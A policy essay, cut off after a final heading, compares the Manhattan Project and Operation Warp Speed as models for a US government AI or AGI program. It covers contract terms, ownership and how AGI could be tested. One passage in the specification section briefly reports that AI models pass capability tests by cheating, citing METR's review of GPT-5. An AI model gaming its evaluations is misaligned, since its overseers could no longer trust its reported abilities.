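# Operation Warp Speed or the Manhattan Project as the Model for a Government AI Program

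## How did the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed work?

The Manhattan Project was the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. Operation Warp Speed, announced in May 2020, was the US program that funded and bought COVID-19 vaccines from private companies. People who want the US government to speed up or take charge of advanced artificial intelligence now use both as models, but the two give the government different roles. In the Manhattan Project, the government owned the plants and everything they produced, while in Operation Warp Speed it acted as an investor and customer and private firms kept their technology.

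### The Manhattan Project

Civilian scientists ran the American bomb effort at first. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the government's wartime research office, briefed President Franklin Roosevelt on British findings about a uranium bomb. Roosevelt told him to find out whether such a bomb could be built and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production. By May 1942 Bush's advisers were considering four ways to make the explosive material. Three of them (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnets) separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from the common form. The fourth made plutonium, a different element, in a nuclear reactor. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, the advisers could not tell which method was most promising, so they recommended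 pursuing all four at once.

Work on that scale needed builders, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction, procurement and the choice of sites. On September 17, 1942, the Army put Colonel Leslie Groves, who had built the Pentagon, in command of the project. Within two days he had secured a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated over. He told the reactor scientists in Chicago that a wrong decision was better than none, and that time was worth more than money. In November the committee above him cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the other three methods straight to full-scale plants, skipping the small pilot plants in which engineers normally find faults. Roosevelt approved the program on December 28, 1942, 26 days after the first controlled chain reaction.

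The expected faults appeared in the full-scale plants. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the first electromagnetic unit leaked and short-circuited until Groves shut it down in December 1943, and the first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant was under construction nearby, although nobody could yet make the porous barrier it needed. Groves continued with both methods and in 1944 added another, thermal diffusion, which the Navy had developed outside his project. The first test took place in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, a little over two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval. The test device and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium, and the Hiroshima bomb used uranium.

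Private companies built and ran the government's plants. The chemical firm DuPont agreed to produce plutonium after warning Groves that mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Critics had accused the firm of profiteering in the First World War, so it asked for only its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also offered the government all its patents from the work and promised to leave the bomb business when the war ended. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont accepted the same terms in 1950, when it agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb. The government would pay every cost, including salaries, and DuPont would hand over all patents and discoveries.

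In 1942 Roosevelt ordered the government to control the project through patents as far as possible. According to the official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization that ran the project, the resulting contract clause let a government officer alone decide whether anyone would file for a patent on an invention and who would hold the rights. The government normally took the rights. The District made exceptions to its standard clauses for a few firms, including DuPont and General Electric. By the end of 1946 its patent lawyers had logged 5,600 inventions.

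Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* puts the cost at $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2019 dollars. In its peak year the project took about 0.4 percent of US economic output, according to Congressional Research Service figures in Live Science's *Obama's Energy Plan Faces Tough Road, History Suggests*. Most of the money went to factories. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending through 1945 at $1.19 billion for Oak Ridge and only about $74 million for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The physics was largely understood before the Army arrived, and the money paid for the means to make a few dozen kilograms of very scarce material.

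### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the Department of Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services. Its stated goal was to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Officials looked for candidates that already had strong laboratory or early trial data and could enter large trials between July and November 2020. The maker also had to show that it could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The program selected six candidates, two on each of three technical platforms, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Only one of those platforms, which uses purified viral protein, had a record in licensed vaccines. The other two delivered genetic instructions to the body's cells, either as messenger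 RNA (mRNA) or inside a harmless virus. If one platform turned out to be unsafe or impossible to manufacture at scale, the program could continue with the others.

The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by March 14, 2021. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) reviewed all six agreements and found that how the government committed the money varied considerably from firm to firm.

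| Company | Platform | First production award, for 100 million doses | When the government paid | US authorization by March 27, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | At milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None |
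| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None |

### Two contracts, and the price of failure

Pfizer, which worked with the German firm BioNTech, took no federal money for development. In July 2020 it signed an advance purchase agreement, which is a contract to buy a product before it exists or has approval. The government promised $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses. It owed nothing until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, authorized or licensed the vaccine, and then it paid as doses arrived. If Pfizer gave up because of bad safety or efficacy data, the government could end the agreement and expect a no-cost settlement within 30 days.

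If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, the government would therefore have paid nothing under this contract. Pfizer would have covered the cost of its research and any doses it had made in advance. Few firms can take on a risk that large, which is a major reason the other five contracts look so different.

Moderna had never brought a product to market when the health department awarded it $430 million in April 2020 for clinical trials and other development work, including preparations for larger-scale manufacturing. In August the Defense Department added a production contract for 100 million doses at $12.25 each. It paid that money in milestone payments, which came due as Moderna completed agreed steps, whether or not the FDA authorized the vaccine. These interim payments eased the company's cash flow. The contract also offered a bonus of $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by January 31,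 2021. The FDA did so on December 18, which made Moderna eligible for up to $300 million more and raised the effective price to $15.25 a dose. The government also had four options to buy further batches of 100 million doses at $16.50 a dose.

Had this vaccine failed, the government could have terminated the contract, but it would not have recovered what it had spent on finished work. The loss would have depended on timing:

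- If the vaccine had failed in trials before Moderna reached any production milestone, the loss would have been at most the $430 million in development money.
- If the FDA had turned the vaccine down after Moderna had completed every production step, the loss could have reached $430 million plus $1.225 billion, or about $1.66 billion.

The bonus and the options would have cost nothing in either case. Both figures are upper limits for these two awards, because the actual amount would have depended on which steps Moderna had finished.

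So the government could put the risk on the seller and pay more per dose, or carry the risk itself and pay less. Pfizer's price was $4.25 above Moderna's, even with the bonus included. Some of that gap presumably paid for the risk, though Pfizer also had development costs to recover. The milestone contracts were risky. By late March 2021, three of the five firms with such contracts still had no US authorization, and disappointing early trial results had delayed Sanofi's large-scale manufacturing.

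### What the development money bought

Paying for development let the government monitor the work. The five companies that took this funding agreed to let federal officials into their factories, where they could watch production and spot trouble early. Pfizer's agreement had no such provision, and officials told GAO they had less insight into Pfizer's work as a result. The government also generally obtained technical data from the production contracts, such as batch records and quality measurements. It did not obtain the vaccines' formulas or the know-how needed to manufacture the vaccines.

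The government also held few patent rights. The companies had developed most of the underlying technology before Operation Warp Speed began, in some cases with public help. The Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million in 2013 for its mRNA platform, and government scientists contributed to the company's COVID-19 vaccine. Even so, defense officials concluded that the government did not own, in whole or substantial part, the patents that the six companies identified as essential. Contracting officials knew of no invention likely to arise from the contracts that would give the government a claim.

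Instead of ownership, the Defense Department negotiated a fallback with every company except Pfizer. A company that went bankrupt or chose to stop making its vaccine, and so could not supply the promised doses, would have to license its technology so that another manufacturer could produce the vaccine for the government. The clause did not cover ordinary production problems, a sharp price rise on a later contract, or the government's wish to have a second firm make more of a successful vaccine. Defense officials conceded that the clause might be hard to use even where it applied, because a new manufacturer would need suitable plants and expertise, and buying more doses from a rival might be quicker.

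In both programs, companies accepted unfamiliar dangers only after the government had taken over much of the legal risk. Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, the health secretary issued a declaration in March 2020 that shielded companies and vaccinators from nearly all injury claims over COVID-19 countermeasures, except those involving willful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a federal compensation program instead. DuPont had wanted similar protection in 1942. The blog post *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* excerpts a memoir in which Groves recalled that the United States assumed all responsibility for the unusual hazards of the firm's work, and that Roosevelt initialed his approval.

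### How the trials went faster

A new vaccine normally goes through animal studies and then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 looks at dosing, side effects and early signs of effectiveness in a larger group, and phase 3 tests safety and efficacy in hundreds to thousands of volunteers, or more. Companies tend to run these steps in sequence partly to save money, since they can use each result to decide whether the next, more expensive step is worth taking. Once the government took on much of the financial risk, companies had much less to save by waiting.

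The companies overlapped steps of vaccine development where they could. At least half began human trials before finishing certain animal studies, and either ran those studies at the same time as the trials or relied on data from older vaccines on the same platform. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 had started it before completing phase 1. One company told GAO that it reviewed trial data in three weeks, when such a review might normally take six months. Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials so that doses would be ready if the results were good, although the doses would be worthless if the results were bad.

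All six still gathered initial safety and antibody results from a small number of people before moving to large trials. The FDA wanted clear and compelling evidence from at least one well-designed phase 3 trial before granting an emergency use authorization, which permits the use of an unlicensed medical product during a declared emergency. The Pfizer and Moderna trials showed about 95 percent efficacy, with a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. A full license application typically includes at least six months of safety data. The FDA accepted the shorter record for emergency authorization, and the trials continued afterward.

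The FDA is part of the health department, one of the two departments that ran Operation Warp Speed, but the FDA, not the program's managers, decided whether to authorize a vaccine. Pfizer's contract tied payment to that decision, so the government did not have to devise its own test for accepting the vaccine.

### Shortfalls, supplies and soldiers

The first shots were given on December 14, 2020, ahead of the January target, but production fell behind. By January 31, 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the 300 million planned, and in February GAO reported that the program had not met its production goal. Manufacturing was the bottleneck because suitable factories and skilled staff were scarce, and one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. Output then rose from an average of 8 million doses a week in the winter to 24 million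 a week by March, and the total stood at 226 million on March 29.

To ease such shortages, the government used priority ratings, which require suppliers to fill rated orders before unrated ones. The Defense Production Act of 1950 now authorizes these ratings, which come in two grades. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of all others. By December 2020, officials had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. The companies generally told GAO that the ratings kept materials flowing. But the rated orders were also beginning to crowd out makers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine.

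Groves had relied on an earlier version of the same tool. According to the Manhattan District's history (1947), Roosevelt personally directed that the bomb take priority over every other war program. The project's official rating was lower, AA-3 in July 1942 and AA-1 only in July 1944, because a conspicuous rating would have attracted attention. But from September 26, 1942, the District could assign AAA, a higher rating, to individual orders that would otherwise have arrived too late. When no rating could secure a material, Groves's staff improvised. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge.

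Both efforts used military logistics, and the Army Corps of Engineers worked on each. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Corps handled land, industrial contracting, power and water for the bomb project, and built whole towns in under two years. For the vaccines, the Corps oversaw construction at private plants and helped speed up equipment shipments. The Defense Department also arranged to lend 16 of its staff to do quality control at two manufacturing sites until the operators could hire enough workers.

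Both programs also left most of the engineering to private contractors and pursued several methods at once, though this strategy helped each program in a different way. Groves's uranium plants were nominally rivals, but none could produce enough material alone, so he eventually fed the partly enriched output of one process into another.

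## What do the proposals for AI ask for, and who would own the work?

A proposal's name is a poor guide to the powers it would give the government. The best-known call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI relies on contracts with private companies and includes no government laboratory. A proposal named after Operation Warp Speed would fund public laboratories but includes no order for a product. Hardly any of the proposals specify who would own the resulting AI.

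### The Commission's race to AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security effects of trade with China. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024), the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and listed this first among its ten key recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first standard matches the usual meaning of AGI, but the second is stricter.

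They asked for two specific measures:

- Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.
- The defense secretary would give a DX rating, the highest priority grade, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

Operation Warp Speed used the same kinds of tools more narrowly. Its officials gave priority ratings to individual supply contracts, while the Commission wanted the top rating for a whole class of goods. A rating that broad would not determine which of two AI companies gets a scarce batch of chips. It would also delay other buyers' orders, as the vaccine ratings had begun to delay those of flu-shot makers.

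The recommendation does not ask for a state laboratory, a government-owned plant or a transfer of patents. The commissioners do ask for government ownership when they want it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) calls for a "Government-Owned, Contractor-Operated" drone factory, the arrangement Groves used at Oak Ridge.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the AGI program to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project had also worked through contracts with industry. It did, but the terms were very different from those of the vaccine contracts. DuPont gave up its patents and ran a plant that the government owned, while Moderna kept its formulas and know-how. The government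 could write an AI contract either way, and the commissioners did not say which they wanted. Kuiken said he would rather have the US government "with this capability" than China's, but a contract that only bought access to an AI system would leave the company holding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The commissioners did not name a budget either. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong, Reuters) reports that they stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy at about $100 billion a year today. Private investors already spend far more than that. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (Congressional Research Service,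 2026) cites a projection of close to $600 billion in AI-related investment in the United States in 2026. Groves paid the whole cost of work that had no other customer, but AI companies have other customers and investors, so they could more easily refuse terms like DuPont's unless the government compelled them.

### Was China racing?

The case for hurrying rested on China. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. But the commission's report of nearly 800 pages mentioned AGI only in the few passages that recommended an American race, and those passages gave no evidence that China had started one. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, an industrial target that a country could meet without trying to build AGI.

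Later evidence also casts doubt on the kind of race Helberg described. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use and were not aiming for AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models that factories, logistics networks and robot makers can adopt cheaply.

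None of this rules out a secret Chinese program, and Kuiken's argument did not depend on proof of one. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that the United States had fallen behind. He also thought it critical to get to AGI first. The interview took place in February 2025, soon after models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had impressed American observers. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said complacency would worry him more than light regulation.

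This argument for insurance is a reasonable case for watching China closely and staying ahead. It is a much weaker case for announcing a race, because the announcement could persuade Beijing to join. Chessen and Martell warn of this, and they doubt the United States would be sure to win. Advanced AI needs huge amounts of electricity and construction, and China is very good at building power plants and data centers.

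The Commission does not seem to have pressed the idea since. Neither the ten key recommendations of 2025 nor the public recommendations in that year's technology chapter included an AGI program. The commissioners did ask for a national "Quantum First" goal by 2030 for cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. They also made one recommendation on advanced technology in a classified annex, so they may have repeated the AGI proposal there. They published their next report on November 18, 2026, when Kuiken was vice chair. The AI measures that Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, describes were defensive. They included security reviews for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and a requirement that exporters of advanced chips certify that sales to China would not crowd out American needs.

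### Aschenbrenner's forecast

*IV. The Project*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (June 2024), is mainly a prediction. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would determine military power, and that officials would not leave it to start-ups once they understood it.

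He expected officials to come to understand it as they had the COVID-19 pandemic. In late February 2020 many officials still dismissed the danger, and within weeks Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. For AI, he expected the trigger to be a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs. By 2026 or 2027, he expected, people in Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Congress would then spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

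Aschenbrenner thought the government could literally nationalize the companies, by taking ownership or direct command of them, but would not have to. He expected a smoother arrangement, a joint venture of cloud companies, AI labs and the government, perhaps set up through defense contracts. The labs would agree to merge more or less "voluntarily", a word he put in quotation marks to acknowledge that the government would be pressuring them. He compared the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. It can sell stealth fighters only to the government but can sell civilian jets freely. Similarly, the government would keep the military uses of superintelligence for itself, and the companies would pursue civilian products privately once the initial danger had passed.

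The Boeing comparison fits the later stage better than the earlier one. Boeing and Lockheed Martin remain separate companies with separate shareholders, and the Pentagon can make them compete, whereas the labs in Aschenbrenner's proposal would merge. Neither historical program required a merger. Groves's contractors stayed separate firms, and Operation Warp Speed deliberately backed rival vaccine makers. A merger would also raise the questions of what each lab's investors would receive and who would own the joint model weights. Aschenbrenner left the details as "a story for another day".

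He called his own version of the project "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standard of American nuclear weapons. Companies may make components for those weapons, he noted, but may never possess a finished one.

### Who should command superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner also thought the government should be in charge, and his argument about the chain of command does not depend on the forecast. His premise is that superintelligence will, at least at first, be the most powerful military weapon in existence. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control the military. If a private lab builds superintelligence, its chief executive or board would control that weapon, and an executive might be able to overthrow the government. He thought the internal checks at AI companies were far too weak to prevent this. He wrote that special governance structures at the labs had "collapsed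 the first time they were tested", apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

One objection is that a government could abuse the same power. Aschenbrenner answered that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but is held back by courts, laws, elections and habits that have lasted for centuries, including the willingness of generals to refuse illegal orders. He added that nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own.

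Part of his own reasoning undercuts this answer. He argued in a footnote that a rogue chief executive would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same would hold for a president or a general. Officers can block an illegal order by refusing it only while the government needs them to carry it out. If AI systems do the work, that protection against a coup weakens inside the government too, and a single merged project leaves no rival lab with comparable systems.

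The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about it, and he suggested Senate confirmation for The Project's key officials. That would help, but senators would approve people before the project began and have no control over particular decisions afterward. Chessen and Martell object more broadly that democracy depends on spreading power, and that secret, centralized AGI development would give it to a few people.

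Aschenbrenner makes a strong case that no executive should have sole command of a weapon like this, but a weaker one that the government should therefore run the only project. Congress could instead forbid private military use, or require public approval before a company deploys a dangerous system, while letting several companies continue development. He rejected regulation mainly because he thought it would be too slow for the crisis he expected, not because of concerns about legitimate authority.

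### An Operation Warp Speed for AI

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, made the case for the other precedent in July 2025, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). His target was a system called AIR-10, which would automate machine-learning research and compress ten years of progress into one. He wanted the government to do the following:

- set the definitions, objectives, benchmarks and tests for AIR-10
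- coordinate computing power and infrastructure
- protect the work from hostile foreign powers
- fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups
- form partnerships with allies and manage public disclosures

Operation Warp Speed worked mainly by buying things, but Laye proposed no purchase, price or milestone payment. Under his proposal, the government would mostly set standards, coordinate and provide security, and its control over disclosures would be closer to Groves's approach in the Manhattan Project than to the vaccine program. He did not say who would own the work. If the government followed the vaccine contracts, the companies would keep their models, but the role of the public laboratories would complicate ownership.

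Laye was certain that this program would achieve AIR-10 within a year. He gave no calculation for that figure, and the vaccine comparison does not provide one, because the vaccine makers already had much of their technology when they started and knew which disease they were trying to prevent.

He also relied on a forecasting workshop that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts. By Laye's account, the participants disagreed about the government's ideal role. Some saw advantages in direct government leadership, particularly for security and coordination. But participants expressed considerable skepticism that officials could manage AI development on a Cold War scale, because private companies were firmly in the lead and the specialists were dispersed. Laye concluded that the workshop had "confirmed" that a new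 Manhattan Project was not feasible. It could not confirm that, because it gathered eleven people's informed opinions about what was likely under the politics of the time, and a major shock of the kind Aschenbrenner described could change those politics.

Chessen and Martell prefer a third precedent, the Apollo program. It cost about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project, but civilians ran it in public. Their version would pay for AI education, safety research, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI. Most of the money would support AI development indirectly, so the government could spend heavily without owning a leading lab.

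### What Washington has done

In November 2025, President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and likened its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It is the largest government effort to which that comparison has been applied. The Energy Department leads it, and the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as uniting 15 federal agencies with industry, academia and the national laboratories. In July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026), officials announced commitments of more than $5 billion for 278 projects chosen from over 5,000 applications.

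That comes to roughly $18 million a project. Groves put most of his money into a few huge plants with a single purpose, whereas the Genesis Mission is a research program that spreads its money over many scientific problems and uses AI as a tool for solving them. Its purpose is not to build AGI. The White House says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence", but it uses the same phrase when discussing school lessons and data center permits, so the phrase isn't evidence of a program like Aschenbrenner's.

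Trump has also declined to control the pace of AI development. On September 19, 2026, he wrote that "we will not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, as Ma (2026) reported in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*. He promised an AI czar and an "AI Force", apparently with a law enforcement role. His administration has still used coercive measures against one company, Anthropic. The Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of its most advanced models, and the Defense Department tried to blacklist it as a supply-chain risk, which a judge ruled illegal. Those measures limited where Anthropic could sell but did not give the government the company's technology or control over its research.

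The most direct proposal for public ownership is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S. 4825), which is not named after either program. It would make certain AI companies transfer a 50 percent stake to a public fund, which would make payments to the public as it grew. The government would get voting rights and board seats. The bill comes closer to nationalization than the Commission's "Manhattan Project" does, although its purpose is to share wealth rather than to build AGI faster. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. Trump has reportedly discussed government stakes in AI firms too, though no details were public as of July 2026. His administration has already invested $8.9 billion in Intel and taken a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that can carry a veto over major decisions.

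As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner's forecast has not come true, but it still could. The U.S. government has not announced an AGI project, the leading labs have not merged, and private investors are paying for the data centers. A secret program is conceivable, but appropriations in the trillions would be hard to hide. He did anticipate the growing alarm, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind agreed on the need to slow down. This was a form of voluntary coordination, but its purpose was the opposite of what he had forecast, and AI subscribers soon filed an antitrust lawsuit over it. The plaintiffs said they would not object if the companies asked the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, so even a voluntary merger might need the government's help.

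His forecast runs to the end of 2028, and he expected the government to move slowly at first and then suddenly, so two years with little government action would not count heavily against him. The bigger problem is that "some form of government AGI project" could describe anything from a large defense contract to a state takeover. A merger of the labs, trillions from Congress and a research team at a secure site would be much clearer signs that he was right.

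## Is there a single product that the government could order?

A government can buy something that does not exist yet if it can describe the thing well enough to recognize it on delivery. Vaccines and the atomic bomb met that condition. AGI does not, at least under the definitions proposed so far, but some narrower AI products do.

### Vaccines, bombs and AI as products

The COVID-19 vaccines had one purpose, preventing a known disease. The FDA, not the sellers, decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective enough to use. Officials could count the doses, and each order ended when the last one arrived.

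The bomb had no outside tester and hardly needed one. Martin and Halina point out that everyone on the project knew after the 1945 test that they had succeeded. An outside tester matters more when people can dispute or fake a result, as they could with a vaccine that protects most recipients but not all.

| | COVID-19 vaccine | Atomic bomb | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent one disease | Cause a nuclear explosion | Do any cognitive work |
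| Unit | A dose | A bomb | None, since copying a model costs almost nothing |
| Test | Large trials, judged by the FDA | A test explosion | No agreed test |
| End | Delivery of the last dose | A working weapon | None, since newer models keep replacing older ones |

Martin and Halina think AI has more in common with the electrical grid, which private firms built piecemeal and governments regulated later. Nobody could have ordered the grid as a finished product. Around 2019, they also argued that a crash program would be risky because nobody understood the principles of intelligence. That objection has weakened because companies have since made rapid progress without that understanding. Their other objection, that experts do not agree on how they would recognize AGI, still holds.

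### The Commission's definition as a specification

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's two standards for AGI would cause opposite problems in a contract. The first, "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, is too easy to claim. It does not specify which humans or which tasks, so a developer could compare its system with average workers on tests that suit it. The second, surpassing the sharpest minds at every task, is almost impossible to meet. If one person remained better at one task, the government could refuse to pay for a system that had already transformed its armed forces. The Commission also did not specify a test or who would conduct it.

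Both sides of such a dispute could cite recent results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. A seller could cite *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that models were still improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers. A buyer could cite weaker results on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

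A contract could use the time horizon as its test, but the measurement becomes less certain as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra cites an estimate of about 12 hours for one leading model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because few of the available tasks were still difficult for the model. If a contract had required 24 hours, nobody could have told whether the model passed.

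METR has since added longer tasks, but its scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A contract that paid the same amount for each tenfold gain would overpay for the easier one.

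A model can also pass a test by cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a review of OpenAI's GPT-5 that detected many such cases. Even passing without cheating might not be enough, because the Commission's definition contains no safety condition. A developer could satisfy it with a system that nobody could control, whereas the FDA would not have authorized a vaccine that worked but seriously harmed many recipients.

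### AIR-10 as a specification

AIR-10 is a better specification. Laye took the term from *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), the report on the forecasting workshop he cited. The report defines AIR-10 as a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving algorithms and model designs. It also describes a test, similar to a vaccine trial, in which organizers would randomly assign some teams to work for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 and others to work for one week with the new system. Judges who did not know which teams had used the system would then compare the results.

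The definition leaves out hardware design and the engineering of large training runs. Laye wanted a system that would compress ten years of overall AI progress into one, and a system could meet this definition without doing that. Anderson-Samways and Delaney acknowledge that nobody may ever run the trial. In that case, a panel of experts would make a subjective judgment, perhaps by comparing each team's pace before and after it got the system.

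The definition also sets no computing budget, and researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress in that model depends on the square root of labor multiplied by computing power. Applied to the trial, it gives two very different pass marks:

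- If the one-week team gets as much computing power in total as the ten-week team, the AI has to make researchers' labor 10 times as productive.
- If both teams get the same computing power per week, the one-week team has a tenth as much in total, and the AI has to make labor 100 times as productive.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models already speed up their work by a factor of about 12. If they are right, AIR-10 may already exist under the first rule but is still far off under the second.

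Even a much lower threshold is hard to judge. METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times, with other reasonable methods giving 1.1 to 2.9. The public cannot fully check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

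Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. Anthropic had some reason to prefer a lower figure because its safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, whereas a seller waiting to be paid for a tenfold speed-up would have reason to prefer a higher one.

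OpenAI says it has already met a similar goal. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Two months later OpenAI published success rates in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users.

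These figures are consistent with the September announcement, because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But a government that had ordered an "intern" on those terms would have to pay for a system that usually needs help with a day's work.

### Pfizer's contract, rewritten for AGI

Suppose the government offered an AI company Pfizer's terms, with a fixed price and no payment until an approved product arrived. Here is how each clause would change:

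- Quantity: Pfizer owed 100 million doses. The AI company would owe one copy of the model weights, because the government could make more copies itself. The contract would also have to cover computing power, which limits how much work the model can do. This clause survives in a different form.
- Price: Pfizer charged $19.50 a dose. A price per copy would mean little, and a lump sum would have to reflect the value of a system whose abilities nobody knows yet. The two sides could agree on a number, but they would have little to base it on.
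- Acceptance test: Pfizer needed the FDA's authorization. No regulator has comparable authority over AGI, and neither proposed definition gives a tester a settled pass mark. This clause fails.
- Delivery: The company could hand over the weights on storage drives. If it released a better model six months later, though, the government would own an outdated one unless the contract also covered successors.
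- Termination: Pfizer could withdraw if its trial data were bad. No single result would show that an AGI program had failed, because the company could always propose a larger training run. A deadline would help, but the two sides would still have to agree on whether the latest model passed.

The government could avoid a final test by making milestone payments, as it did with Moderna. For example, it could pay for a completed training run or a finished data center. But it would be funding research and construction with no assurance of receiving AGI.

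### The same contract for narrower products

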